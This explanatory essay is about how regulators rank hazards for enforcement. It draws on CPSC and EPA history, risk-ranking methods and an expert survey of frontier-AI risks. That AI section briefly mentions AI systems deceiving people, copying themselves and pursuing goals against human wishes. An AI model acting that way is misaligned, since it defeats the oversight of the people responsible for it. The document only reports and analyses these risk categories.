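# Which hazards should a regulator tackle first? Enforcement priorities for a dangerous new technology, with frontier AI as the case

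## What does a regulator rank, and which orders have been proposed?

A regulator that oversees a dangerous technology has to decide which hazards to deal with first, because there are usually more than its staff can address through rules, inspections and court cases. Its enforcement priorities are the hazards, duties or companies to which it gives staff, inspections or legal action before others. Agencies for consumer products, chemicals and nuclear power have faced this problem for decades. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has recently raised it too.

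The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) shows what can happen when a new regulator starts work without an order of priority. It opened in May 1973 with more than 10,000 kinds of product on the market and some 2.5 million companies under its authority. Consumer products injured an estimated 20 million Americans a year and killed about 30,000. Four years later the Commission had issued standards under its founding act for three products: swimming pool slides, architectural glass and matchbooks.

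Critics complained that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had begun with minor matters. In *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Needs To Issue Safety Standards Faster* (1977), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the three products covered by the Commission's standards accounted for 75,500 of the roughly 8 million product injuries that emergency rooms treated in 1976, or less than 1 percent. The standards had taken 834 days on average, although Congress had allowed 330. The Commission had also used no priority criteria to select the projects it was working on in January 1977, and GAO thought the Commission's slowness in setting priorities helped explain why it was not working on the most hazardous products.

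The first standard that CPSC proposed under the act was for swimming pool slides, because the industry asked for one. Anyone could petition for a standard, the Commission had 120 days to answer, and a petitioner whom it refused or ignored could sue. In mid-1973 the swimming pool trade association petitioned for a slide standard together with Aqua Slide 'N' Dive, a manufacturer that had made 95 percent of the 350,000 slides then in use. The company admitted that it wanted to head off a ban or a forced repurchase of its slides, according to Judge Roney (1978), who wrote the federal appeals court's decision on the standard. CPSC had set no order of its own, so a company with a great deal at stake could in effect put its own product first.

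### Hazard, risk and kinds of harm

Whether pool slides were a minor matter depends on whether one ranks hazards or risks. A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely that harm is. A risk is possible harm, judged by both its probability and its severity. Pool slides were a serious hazard because adults who went down headfirst, usually on their first try, could hit the bottom of the pool and be paralyzed. But the risk was tiny. The Commission found only 11 cases of paraplegia in six years, and industry figures put the chance for slide users at about one in 10 million, which Roney pointed out was lower than the average person's chance of being killed by lightning.

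Acute harm, such as a broken neck, follows suddenly from an identifiable event. Chronic harm, such as lung disease from years of breathing asbestos dust, builds up slowly or appears long after exposure. Regulators receive much more evidence of acute harm. The Commission's main source of data was a network of 119 hospitals that reported product injuries from their emergency rooms, and according to GAO, the projections from it covered about 40 percent of the injuries that needed medical treatment. An emergency room records a broken neck on the day it happens, but rarely records an illness that began with a product the patient used fifteen years earlier. A regulator that ranks hazards by such counts therefore favours acute harm, perhaps without anyone having argued for it.

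Writing a rule and enforcing it also make different demands on staff. The slide standard took a committee, an engineering consultant, a public hearing, an economic study and then a defence in court, but most of that work happens once. With enforcement, somebody has to keep checking whether the products on sale comply, and every check takes time from another. An agency may therefore need separate orders for the rules it writes and the companies it inspects, and these may not match. In the mid-1970s, after GAO had found weaknesses in the Commission's enforcement, the Senate Consumer Subcommittee held a hearing on the Commission, which opened with a statement that safety regulations do little good if nobody enforces them.

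The shortage has persisted. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1988) reported that the agency had 814 full-time employees in April 1981 and 502 in August 1987. Over those years, regional offices lost more than half their staff and headquarters lost just under a third. A 1997 GAO report with the same title estimated that the agency oversaw about 15,000 types of product. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*, from autumn 2026, describes more than a year of further cuts and reports that former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever.

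### Why no single number settles the order

A fixed safety threshold would make hazards much easier to rank. If a society could name one acceptable level of risk, its regulators could measure every hazard against it, ignore those below it and start with those furthest above. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff explained in *Acceptable Risk* (1994) that such a number is attractive because it would settle the value questions once, when the agency set the standard, and technical staff could then monitor compliance mechanically.

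Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and three colleagues had argued years earlier, in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), that no such number exists. They wrote the report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Cambridge University Press published the book version, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981. They argued that people choose between courses of action, each with its own mixture of risks, costs and benefits, so the acceptable risk in a particular decision is whatever risk comes with the best available option. It changes if a better option turns up, or if the people deciding change their values or their beliefs about the facts.

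Roney cites a Senate report on the consumer product act, which gives the example of a sharp knife. Its risk may be reasonable because a blunt knife is useless, but the same blade may pose an unreasonable risk in a child's cutlery set. Roney reasoned similarly in the slide case. He thought the injury so terrible that almost any standard that really promised to reduce it would seem justified, even at a risk of one in 10 million. But the Commission had only an untested theory that its warning signs would work and no adequate evidence that a chain across the ladder would prevent drownings. The court set both requirements aside, along with the installation instructions. It counted the weakness of the remedy against the requirements as well as the remoteness of the danger. Other courts had found remote risks unreasonable where a standard promised to eliminate them.

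In the 1994 essay Fischhoff added a complaint about fairness. A rule might set a one-in-a-million limit on the risk to a person who lives at a factory's boundary for 70 years. Such a rule treats a worker who chose to live by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived. Fischhoff proposed that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, but conceded that measuring everyone's trade-offs would be daunting. The test matters for priorities because a regulator that ranks hazards by total harm will pass over one whose harm is small overall but falls entirely on a few people who get nothing in return.

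Fischhoff and colleagues sorted the methods for choosing between options into three groups. Professional judgment relies on technical experts, who may only partly understand a new hazard and may consider it only from the viewpoint of their own discipline. "Bootstrapping" follows historical precedent, which can repeat old mistakes and offers little help with a hazard that has no history. Formal analysis, such as cost-benefit analysis, models the problem and calculates the best decision, but the answer depends on which options and consequences the analyst included. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that each method favours particular interests and solutions, so choosing one is "a political decision with a distinct message about who should rule".

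### Six orders and a lottery

Deciding which hazard to tackle first requires the same kind of value judgments. A regulator could follow any of at least six simple schemes. Each has some merit, but they often give conflicting answers.

- Start with the hazards that have the most visible consequences. The public can see both the harm and the regulator's response to it, which helps a young agency win trust, and a visible harm is easier to prove in court.
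- Start with the hazards that have the least visible consequences. People can avoid a harm they can see, or complain about it, or sue. Where they cannot see it, the regulator may be the only protection they have.
- Start with the greatest potential for catastrophe, regardless of its likelihood. Some losses are too large to recover from, and trial and error is no way to learn about them. Estimates of likelihood for a new technology also tend to be poor, which is a reason not to lean on them.
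- Start with the highest ratio of chronic to acute harm. Accidents attract attention without any help, while slow harm can accumulate for years before anyone counts it. Ratios behave oddly, however. A product that causes ten slow illnesses and one accident a year (10 to 1) would go ahead of a product that causes 1,000 illnesses and 500 accidents (2 to 1).
- Start with the hazards that have quick, cheap fixes, such as child-proof caps on medicine bottles. A little effort prevents some harm straight away and leaves staff free for the next problem.
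- Start with the hazards that offer the widest range of control options. The more ways there are to intervene, the better the odds that one of them works and that the industry can live with it. Pool slides would have scored well here: the Commission could change the angle of entry, warn users, recommend a depth of water or block the ladder.

A more radical alternative is to tackle hazards in random order. A company that cannot predict when the regulator will get to it has a reason to behave well all the time.

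Critics of the slide standard seem to have had in mind an order outside these six, worst-first, in which the largest risk gets attention first. Worst-first requires an estimate of both probability and severity for every hazard on the list, whereas most of the six schemes depend on a single feature, which may be part of their appeal to an agency with poor data. Some of the six still need information that a regulator may lack. An agency that wants to start with cheap fixes has to know what its work costs, and in 1977 the Commission could not tell GAO how much it had spent on any one product hazard.

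The first two schemes are opposites by design, but schemes that look compatible can conflict just as badly. Suppose an agency has one free team and two hazards to consider. A type of lawnmower injures 1,000 people a year, and a guard costing a few dollars would prevent most of the injuries. A chemical store beside a town has never hurt anyone, but a single fire there could kill 20,000 people, and making it safe would take years of engineering. The team goes to the lawnmower under "cheap fixes first" and to the chemical store under "catastrophe first". Better data would not resolve the disagreement, because an agency certain of all these facts would still have to decide which rule to follow.

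The Commission itself adopted several orders together. In October 1977, two months before GAO's report came out, it published its *Policy on establishing priorities for Commission action*. The main criteria are the frequency and severity of injuries, but the policy also gives weight to chronic illness and future injuries, to risks that consumers cannot foresee, to children and other vulnerable people, and to products that the agency can deal with using few staff. Some of these criteria apply only if other factors are equal, and the policy offers no rule for the more common case in which they are not. The Commission stressed that the sequence of the criteria does not indicate their relative importance, and it left the final choice to a majority vote of its members.

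This is close to having no fixed order, and it has lasted. CPSC was still citing the 1977 criteria in a recent regulatory plan. Commissioners can respond to a new hazard without rewriting the policy, and they make the value judgment openly, by voting, when a formula might have hidden it. But outsiders can't predict what the agency will do next, and they can't easily show that it chose badly, because almost any choice will satisfy at least one criterion.

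Frontier AI makes the conflict between the schemes harder to avoid, because one product can have several of the features they prioritize. A general-purpose model might give one user plainly bad advice, slowly weaken the skills of millions of others, and help someone carry out an attack that causes very large losses. Only some of these problems have cheap fixes. A product safety agency can deal with the lawnmowers first and the chemical store later, but a regulator of frontier AI may have to choose between hazards within a single model.

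## Can hazards be scored and the worst taken first?

An agency can tackle the worst hazard first only if it can tell which one is worst. The usual tool is comparative risk assessment, a structured exercise in which people rank unlike hazards. According to *Comparative Risk Projects* (Konisky, 1999), the premise is that an agency with such a ranking can direct its effort to the worst problems and stop wasting it on small ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the first attempt by a federal agency in 1986 and 1987, and that attempt became the model for many later ones.

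When EPA opened in 1970, soot, smoke and raw sewage were its obvious priorities. By the mid-1980s the most visible pollution had eased, and the agency faced problems that were harder to judge, such as indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Morgenstern (1987) wrote in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* that, in theory, an agency should list its opportunities to prevent harm and work down from the best until the budget runs out. Morgenstern directed the EPA office behind the study and knew that the agency did not work this way. It had nine major statutes to administer and could not meet all their goals, and Congress gave it no credit for missing one goal to work on a more important one.

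### Thirty-one problems and four kinds of risk

About 75 career managers and experts from all of EPA's programs worked on the study, *Unfinished Business*, for about nine months. They divided the agency's field into 31 problems, mostly following existing programs, so that each rank would correspond to something with a budget. Four work groups then each ranked the problems by one type of harm: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as spoiled views and corroded buildings. Nobody combined the four rankings, which would have required judging how bad a dead lake is compared with a case of cancer.

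The staff also left out how easily EPA could control each risk, whether people took it on voluntarily, what benefits came with it, and whether EPA had any legal power over it. Morgenstern conceded that leaving out controllability made the project less threatening to the people taking part, because the results could not translate directly into recommended priorities.

The cancer group began with estimates of annual cases that EPA programs had already made for other purposes. According to the cancer volume of EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), the group soon found that these numbers were not enough to rank the hazards. Indoor radon, with an estimated 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year, tied for first with workers' exposure to chemicals, for which the group had an estimate of only about 250 cases. But that estimate covered just four substances, and workers might be exposed to more than 20,000,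 so the ranking in effect depended on the group's guess about the rest.

That guess could be badly wrong in either direction. Morgenstern described the same difficulty with hazardous air pollutants, where EPA had reasonable data on about 30 chemicals out of hundreds or thousands. Those 30 might account for only a small part of the total risk, or they might be far worse than the rest because the agency had chosen to study the worst ones first.

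Some estimates came from such different methods that their order meant little. For abandoned waste sites, the cancer group extrapolated from 35 sites to about 25,000 and got just over 1,000 cases a year. For drinking water, it used contaminants that surveys had detected in public supplies and got 400 to 1,000. Waste sites therefore ranked above drinking water, although most of the cancer risk from those sites was assumed to reach people through their drinking water. The ranking also depended on how the group defined each problem. It counted cancer-causing particles under "hazardous air pollutants", and "criteria air pollutants" (common ones such as ozone and lead, for which EPA sets air quality standards) fell to 22nd. Criteria air pollutants would have ranked considerably higher if the group had counted the particles there instead.

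The group assessing non-cancer health risks had a harder job because it had no common unit of harm. One cancer case can at least be counted as equal to another, but it is unclear how many stained teeth equal a poisoning. The non-cancer volume of *Unfinished Business* describes a scoring system that combined the severity of a chemical's effects, its potency and the number of people exposed. The group scored a few representative chemicals for each problem and scaled up. For pesticide residues on food, it studied three chemicals out of perhaps 160 that might matter. Four problems, including pesticide residues and worker exposure, moved between "high" and "medium" depending on how the group scaled up, and it put all four in "high". It declined to rank more finely than three broad categories, which it thought differed in total risk by a factor of about 100 or more.

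The exercise handled new technologies worst. The cancer group placed new toxic chemicals 15th by consensus, without data, and put biotechnology in the bottom category because nobody knew of an engineered substance that caused cancer. The non-cancer group declined to rank either. A finished list doesn't show whether a hazard ranks low because it is harmless or because nobody has studied it, and anyone who asks experts to rank the risks of frontier AI will face the same problem.

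### Why EPA's effort did not match the ranks

No problem ranked high on all four kinds of risk, or low on all four. Rankings could differ sharply even within human health. Accidental releases of toxic chemicals ranked near the bottom for cancer, since a short exposure rarely causes it, but in the top group for other harm to health. The table shows the two health rankings alongside EPA's effort at the time and the public's concern in national polls.

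| Problem | Cancer rank | Other harm to health | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker exposure to chemicals | Joint 1st | High | Low | Medium |
| Indoor radon | Joint 1st | Medium | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | Joint 4th | High | Low | Low |
| Abandoned hazardous waste sites | 8th | Low | High | High |
| Accidental toxic releases | 25th | High | Low | High |
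| Global warming | No risk identified | Not ranked | Low | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that EPA's priorities followed public opinion more closely than they followed the estimated risks. The pattern was clear for waste sites and indoor air, but not for accidents at chemical plants, which worried the public a great deal and which EPA was doing little about. The pattern need not mean that officials were responding to opinion polls directly. Voters alarmed by a waste dump had pressed Congress, which had passed a law that EPA was carrying out.

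*EPA Staff Ranks Environmental Problems According to Danger* (1987), from the activist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, added in its headline that the agency was "missing the boat". The EPA study itself was more careful, noting that a problem may rank low because the agency already controls it. Morgenstern gave the example of water pollution from industry and cities, which might return if EPA relaxed its controls. That explanation did not fit hazardous waste, where current risks looked low even without a long history of effort.

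Konisky (2001), in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, distinguishes inherent risk, which would exist without controls, from residual risk, which remains once controls are in place. *Unfinished Business* ranked residual risk, so it could suggest where more effort might help, but it could not show what would happen if EPA withdrew effort elsewhere.

A regulator planning inspections also needs to know whether the study's ranking assumed full compliance with the rules, and accounts of the study disagree. Morgenstern says that the staff assessed risks under the controls in place at the time, without assuming that companies would comply fully. Konisky defines residual risk as what remains under full compliance. On that definition, the ranking leaves out any harm that companies cause by breaking the rules. Enforcement exists to prevent that harm, so an agency that used such a ranking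 to assign its inspectors would send them to the wrong places.

### *Reducing Risk* and the budget

In 1989 William Reilly, the new head of EPA, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the study. The Board formed a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers from outside EPA. Its report, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), praised the agency's courage in making the comparison but criticized much of the ranking. The list of 31 problems mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of victims, so the items overlapped and were hard to compare. The list also left out the loss of habitat and genetic diversity, which the Board thought very serious. The subcommittee on human health doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data then available.

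The Board thought that even with better data, someone would have to make value judgments, such as whether a risk to old people is more serious than a risk to infants, or cancer more serious than infertility. It also wanted the ranking to give heavy weight to how long a harm lasts and how far it spreads, so that lasting and widespread problems would count as relatively high risks even on incomplete evidence. It compared early action against the gravest of these problems to paying an insurance premium.

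The first of its ten recommendations was that EPA should direct its efforts to "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which may not be found among the largest risks. Suppose one hazard kills 1,000 people a year and the agency can prevent 10 of those deaths, while another kills 200 and the agency can prevent 150. If the agency took the worst hazard first, it would start with the one that kills 1,000, but under the Board's rule it would start with the other. Another recommendation told EPA to use whatever discretion it had to shift its budget toward the most serious risks.

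GAO found that EPA had little flexibility to set priorities by risk across the whole agency, because its powers came from a dozen or so environmental statutes, each with its own philosophy and standards. Shifrin (1992) reports in *Not by Risk Alone* that the research budget was also constrained. Separate laws paid for separate kinds of research, and Congress kept adding earmarked items that nobody compared with one another. EPA routinely described pollution prevention as a top priority, yet the 1991 request for research on it was $11.3 million, less than the cost of cleaning up a single failed recycling plant.

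There is little evidence that EPA moved money to the problems it ranked highest. Konisky writes that *Unfinished Business* did not immediately lead the agency to reallocate its resources. In 1990 the Science Advisory Board still saw little correlation between EPA's spending on a problem and the risk it posed. Reilly, however, wrote in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) that risk reduction was already guiding budget decisions. He cited a Great Lakes cleanup strategy as an example of the new approach, but gave no figures for money moving from low-ranked problems to high-ranked ones. He also promised not to relax enforcement of any existing law, and said EPA had set records in virtually every category of enforcement in 1989 and broken them in 1990. That was probably wise politically, but an agency that steps up all its enforcement isn't using a ranking to decide what to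 enforce first.

The ranking bore only indirectly on enforcement. Morgenstern thought senior officials should decide which problems to address and leave each program's manager to choose between writing rules and pursuing companies that break them. A ranking of 31 broad problems is little help to a manager deciding which factory to inspect next.

Ranking seems to have had more influence within programs, where the items are alike. Comparing one waste site with another is much easier than comparing waste sites with radon. Superfund, EPA's program for abandoned waste sites, scores sites by hazard. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that the order of cleanup often departed from a separate health ranking of the sites, because EPA also considered future risks and other factors. But emergency waste removals were more frequent at the more hazardous sites, cleanup there received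 more money, and OTA found no evidence that the worst sites were getting lower priority.

Comparative risk assessment nevertheless spread widely. By 2001, all ten of EPA's regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities had completed projects. Konisky found that no two had used exactly the same list of problems, and that seemingly minor differences in design could greatly change the rankings. For example, *Unfinished Business* split outdoor air pollution into three problems, while Vermont treated it as one. Splitting a large hazard into three can lower the rank of each part even though the total risk is the same.

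### Worst by what measure?

Most of these projects counted illnesses or deaths where they could. Deaths are easier to count than most harms and everybody agrees that they matter, but a count of deaths gives the same weight to the death of a child and the death of a ninety-year-old. Some analysts therefore count life-years, the years the victims would otherwise have lived. If one hazard kills 100 elderly people a year, each with about 8 years left, and another kills 20 children a year, each with about 70 years left, the first is worse by deaths (100 to 20) but the second is worse by life-years (1,400 to 800).

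Totals also don't show how a risk is spread. The cancer group ranked problems mainly by the number of cases in the whole population. People who apply pesticides faced uniformly high individual risks, but there were few of them. Their roughly 100 cancers a year therefore ranked well below the 6,000 that the group estimated from residues on everybody's food. The group noted high individual risks in its comments but did not base the ranking on them. A regulator who shares Fischhoff's concern for people who bear a risk and get nothing in return might well reverse the order of these two problems.

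"Which Risks First?" (1997), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, proposes a test that counts life-years but also takes such concerns into account. The regulator first estimates how many decently livable life-years are at stake. It then asks whether the risk is unfairly distributed, especially dreaded, involuntary or difficult to avoid, and adjusts the estimate accordingly. Suppose a risk to motorcyclists and a risk to the neighbours of a chemical plant each put 1,000 life-years at stake. The regulator would tackle the risk from the plant first, because the neighbours did not choose it and could escape it only by moving house.

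Because Sunstein's test starts from life-years, public alarm alone can't put a hazard at the top. To depart from life-years, the regulator has to say which quality of the risk justifies it, and a mistaken belief about how many people the hazard kills doesn't qualify. Lay people often judge risks by qualities that a death count omits, so the test gives official weight to some of their judgments while excluding factual errors.

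The weak point is the size of the adjustment, because nobody can look up whether dread should add 10 percent to a hazard's life-years or double them. Sunstein's qualities also overlap. A risk is less voluntary if it is hard to avoid, so a careless regulator could count the same objection twice. In other work from the same year, he argued that hardly any risk is purely voluntary or involuntary, and that the useful questions are how much people know about a risk and how difficult or expensive it would be for them to avoid it. An agency can at least investigate those questions.

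### Scoring several qualities at once

A regulator can also decline to pick a single measure. The physicist Christoph Hohenemser, the geographer Robert Kates and the psychologist Paul Slovic did this in "The Nature of Technological Hazard" (1983). They scored 93 hazards, from aspirin to nuclear war, on 12 descriptors:

- whether the technology is meant to harm living things
- how large an area it affects
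- how concentrated the release is compared with natural background levels
- how long the release persists
- how often it recurs
- how many people are exposed
- how long the harm takes to appear
- how many people it kills in a year
- how many it could kill in a single event
- whether it threatens future generations
- how much it could harm other species
- how much it has harmed them already

Several of the scales were logarithmic, so each additional point meant roughly ten times as much. This let the researchers rate a bicycle and a nuclear weapon on the same scale without precise figures for either.

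Many of the descriptors rose and fell together. For instance, harm that takes a long time to appear tends to come from releases that persist. Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic reduced the 12 descriptors to five dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated scores. They then classed each hazard by the dimensions, if any, on which it was extreme. Car crashes were "common killers", airliner crashes were "rare catastrophes", and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was a "diffuse global threat". Nuclear war was extreme on more than one dimension, while the bicycle was not extreme on any.

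The taxonomy profiles each hazard but does not rank them. It can show that of two hazards with the same annual deaths, one kills people steadily while the other could kill many at once. Hazards that are extreme on several dimensions are natural candidates for early attention. But the taxonomy can't determine whether a hazard that kills people regularly should come before a rare catastrophe, because that depends on how much the regulator cares about each dimension.

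Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University thought that a well-informed group could rank risks by discussing them. Keith Florig, Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues set out the procedure in "A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks" (2001). Organizers first define the risks so that they don't overlap and choose which attributes to describe. They write a short summary sheet for each risk in a common format, covering matters such as expected deaths and injuries, the largest number of deaths in one event, the delay before harm appears, how well scientists understand the risk, and how far people can control their own exposure. Then they recruit participants, who rank the risks alone and in groups. Finally, they report the results, including what people disagreed about and why.

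Participants rank the risks by overall impression. They also say how much each attribute matters to them, and these weights are used to calculate a second ranking. Someone might rank lightning high by impression but give little weight to the attributes on which it scores badly. They will see the conflict and can revise either answer. The group then discusses the risks, and afterwards individuals can revise again.

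To test the method, the team invented a middle school with 22 risks to its pupils, including bus accidents, food poisoning and asbestos, and asked 218 risk managers to rank them. Rankings made by impression agreed reasonably well with rankings made by calculation, for both individuals and groups. Participants were satisfied with the process and the result. They also produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most, which is encouraging for an agency whose staff disagree about values. Agreement was lower for a set of risks whose attributes varied more, and these are arguably closer to what a real regulator faces. The test also involved no lobbying, and no participant stood to lose a budget if the group ranked their program last.

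### How a matrix can put the smaller risk first

Few regulators or companies have time to deliberate on this scale. Many use a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. Staff put each hazard in a cell, and the colour of the cell gives its priority. In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a matrix can rank two hazards in the wrong order even when staff fill it in correctly.

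The problem comes from grouping probabilities and severities into bands. For example, a matrix might define "low" probability as below 10 percent a year, "medium" probability as 10 to 50 percent a year, and "medium" severity as 100 to 1,000 injuries.

| | Chance in a year | Injuries if it happens | Cell in the matrix | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 11% | 110 | Medium chance, medium severity | 12.1 |
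| Hazard B | 9% | 950 | Low chance, medium severity | 85.5 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected harm is seven times as large. This happens because A's slightly higher probability puts it in a higher probability band, and both hazards fall in the same severity band even though B is much more severe.

Cox showed that such errors can be common and need not cancel out, especially when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as is often the case in practice. Let probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, cut both scales at 0.5, and suppose that the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with scores of 0.4 and 0.35 falls in the lowest cell, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with scores of 0.6 and 0.15 falls in a higher cell, but its risk is only 0.09. Every hazard in the lowest cell is a larger risk than every hazard in a higher cell,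 so an agency that used the cells to choose between two such hazards would do worse than if it chose at random.

Finer bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. Cox also found that typical matrices have poor resolution, sometimes ranking fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and unambiguously. The severity score often contains an unstated judgment, such as whether one death is worse than 50 broken legs, and two people filling in the same form may judge differently. A matrix makes an agency's guesses look firmer than they are, and an agency that has reliable numbers can multiply them without using a matrix.

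In "What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?" (2009), Cox argued that exact scores can mislead too, because an agency usually funds several risk reductions at once, and their results may depend on each other. Suppose an illness is equally likely to come from the water or the air, and an agency can afford two of three programs. Program A would save 100 lives and program B would save 98, but only if the cause is the water. Program C would save 90, but only if the cause is the air. The expected savings are 50, 49 and 45 lives, so an agency that follows a priority list would choose A and B, and would save nobody if the cause is the air. Choosing A and C would save fewer lives on average (95 instead of 99) but at least 90 in either case.

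An agency might reasonably prefer either pair. But a list that scores each program separately cannot show this choice, because the value of C depends on whether A is already in the plan. Cox recommended choosing the best combination of actions, as an investor chooses a portfolio. This is sound where an agency knows roughly what each action would achieve, but for a hazard as poorly understood as biotechnology was in 1987, it requires even more information than the ranking did.

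### Can a ranking inform a decision without making it?

People who build rankings usually answer most of these objections by saying that rankings are meant only to inform decisions. The cancer volume of *Unfinished Business* warned readers not to treat its ranking as a list of priorities for regulation, since it ignored cost, legal authority and every harm except cancer. EPA still thought the information would help officials set priorities. The Carnegie Mellon team likewise offered its rankings as an input to decisions about managing risk.

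Morgenstern's version is the most persuasive, because he explained why a ranking of risks can be useful even without data on costs. He suspected that the first steps against any problem achieve more per dollar than later ones. If so, initial spending on a large, neglected risk is likely to do more good than additional spending on a small one that already gets plenty. For radon, which EPA could not regulate in the ordinary way, the early steps might be research and public education. He admitted that his office had not done the analysis to support this. Still, an agency could sensibly use a rough ranking to look for hazards that rank high and get almost no funding.

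Calling the ranking an input is a weaker reply to Cox. A decision-maker can add cost to a ranking that ignores it, but can't correct a matrix that puts smaller risks first without seeing which pairs are reversed. The non-cancer group's broad categories are easier to defend, since the group believed the risks in one category were a hundred times those in the next, and only a very large error would reverse their order. Its members were confident in the overall picture but said their method was rough and probably impossible to replicate. The cancer group warned against reading much into the order of neighbouring problems, and acknowledged that different members might have reached somewhat different conclusions.

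The reply also avoids the question of which hazards should get less attention. Finkel and Golding's *Worst Things First?* (1994), a collection on the debate that followed the EPA studies, points out that a society that sets national priorities has to take responsibility for paying less attention to some problems than it does now. *Unfinished Business* was no help in choosing those problems, because it never measured what would happen if EPA eased off. An agency can use a ranking to ask for more money for the hazards at the top. But if its budget is fixed, it has to cut some inspections, and it needs to know how much harm its current inspections prevent to decide which ones.

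## How do experts rank the risks of AI, and how far can the ranking guide enforcement?

Regulators of frontier AI have few past inspections to learn from, and for many hazards they have no record of harm. The best substitute is probably the judgment of people who study these risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks of AI. The study is a comparative risk assessment, like EPA's, except that the participants answered questionnaires separately and few worked in government.

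### Three rounds of questionnaires

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025, with reasons if they wished. In October and again in November, they saw how the others had answered and why, and could change their own ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous colleague to sway the group. Reading the comments also helps people who disagree only because they understood a definition differently.

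The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. The 24 include discrimination, scams, loss of privacy, and AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes (misalignment). A few are conditions that make other harms more likely, such as competition between developers and weak regulation.

Experts rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The researchers defined every level for ten types of harm. The top three levels for three of those types were:

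| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately gave no further detail, so one expert may have imagined better safety testing while another imagined an international treaty.

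### The five most severe risks

To get a single severity score, the researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighting each level by the points it received. These five risks scored highest under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 |
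| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself, that could let an AI system cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

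The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities (12 percent); weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent); environmental harm (12 percent); power centralization (11 percent); and inequality and unemployment (11 percent).

The scores are too close to put the top five in a meaningful order. Three are tied, and only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The average also hides differences that matter to a regulator. A hazard certain to cause "substantial" harm, which might injure 50 people, scores 3. So does a hazard with an even chance of causing "negligible" or "catastrophic" harm, which might kill millions.

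The order therefore depends on the measure. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) took the five risks with the highest mean severity and listed them by their probability of catastrophe. One of them, false information, is not among the five likeliest catastrophes. Its probability was 12.8 percent, compared with about 17 percent for misalignment and, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, 17 percent for environmental harm.

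### What counts as a catastrophe?

The definition of catastrophe treats a loss of $100 billion as equal to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. US agencies usually value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths, which counts as severe on the study's scale for physical harm. A risk that mainly costs money can thus reach the top level much more easily than one that mainly kills people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and suggest that the harm from permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million.

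A catastrophe in this study doesn't have to be a single event. The question, as published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asks how likely each level of harm is "over the next 5 years", so losses of $20 billion a year for five years would seem to qualify. One participant thought pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below that amount. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts were supposed to use the highest level that applied, so a risk needed a plausible route to catastrophe through only one of the ten types.

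The lower levels have the opposite problem, because AI is so widely used that almost any risk can reach them. One participant pointed out that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year each lost a year's work, the damage would exceed $1 million, enough to count as "substantial". This may be one reason typical scores cluster around that level. The example also leaves out any gains to the designers' former customers, which the scale has no way to subtract.

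### Who rated which risk?

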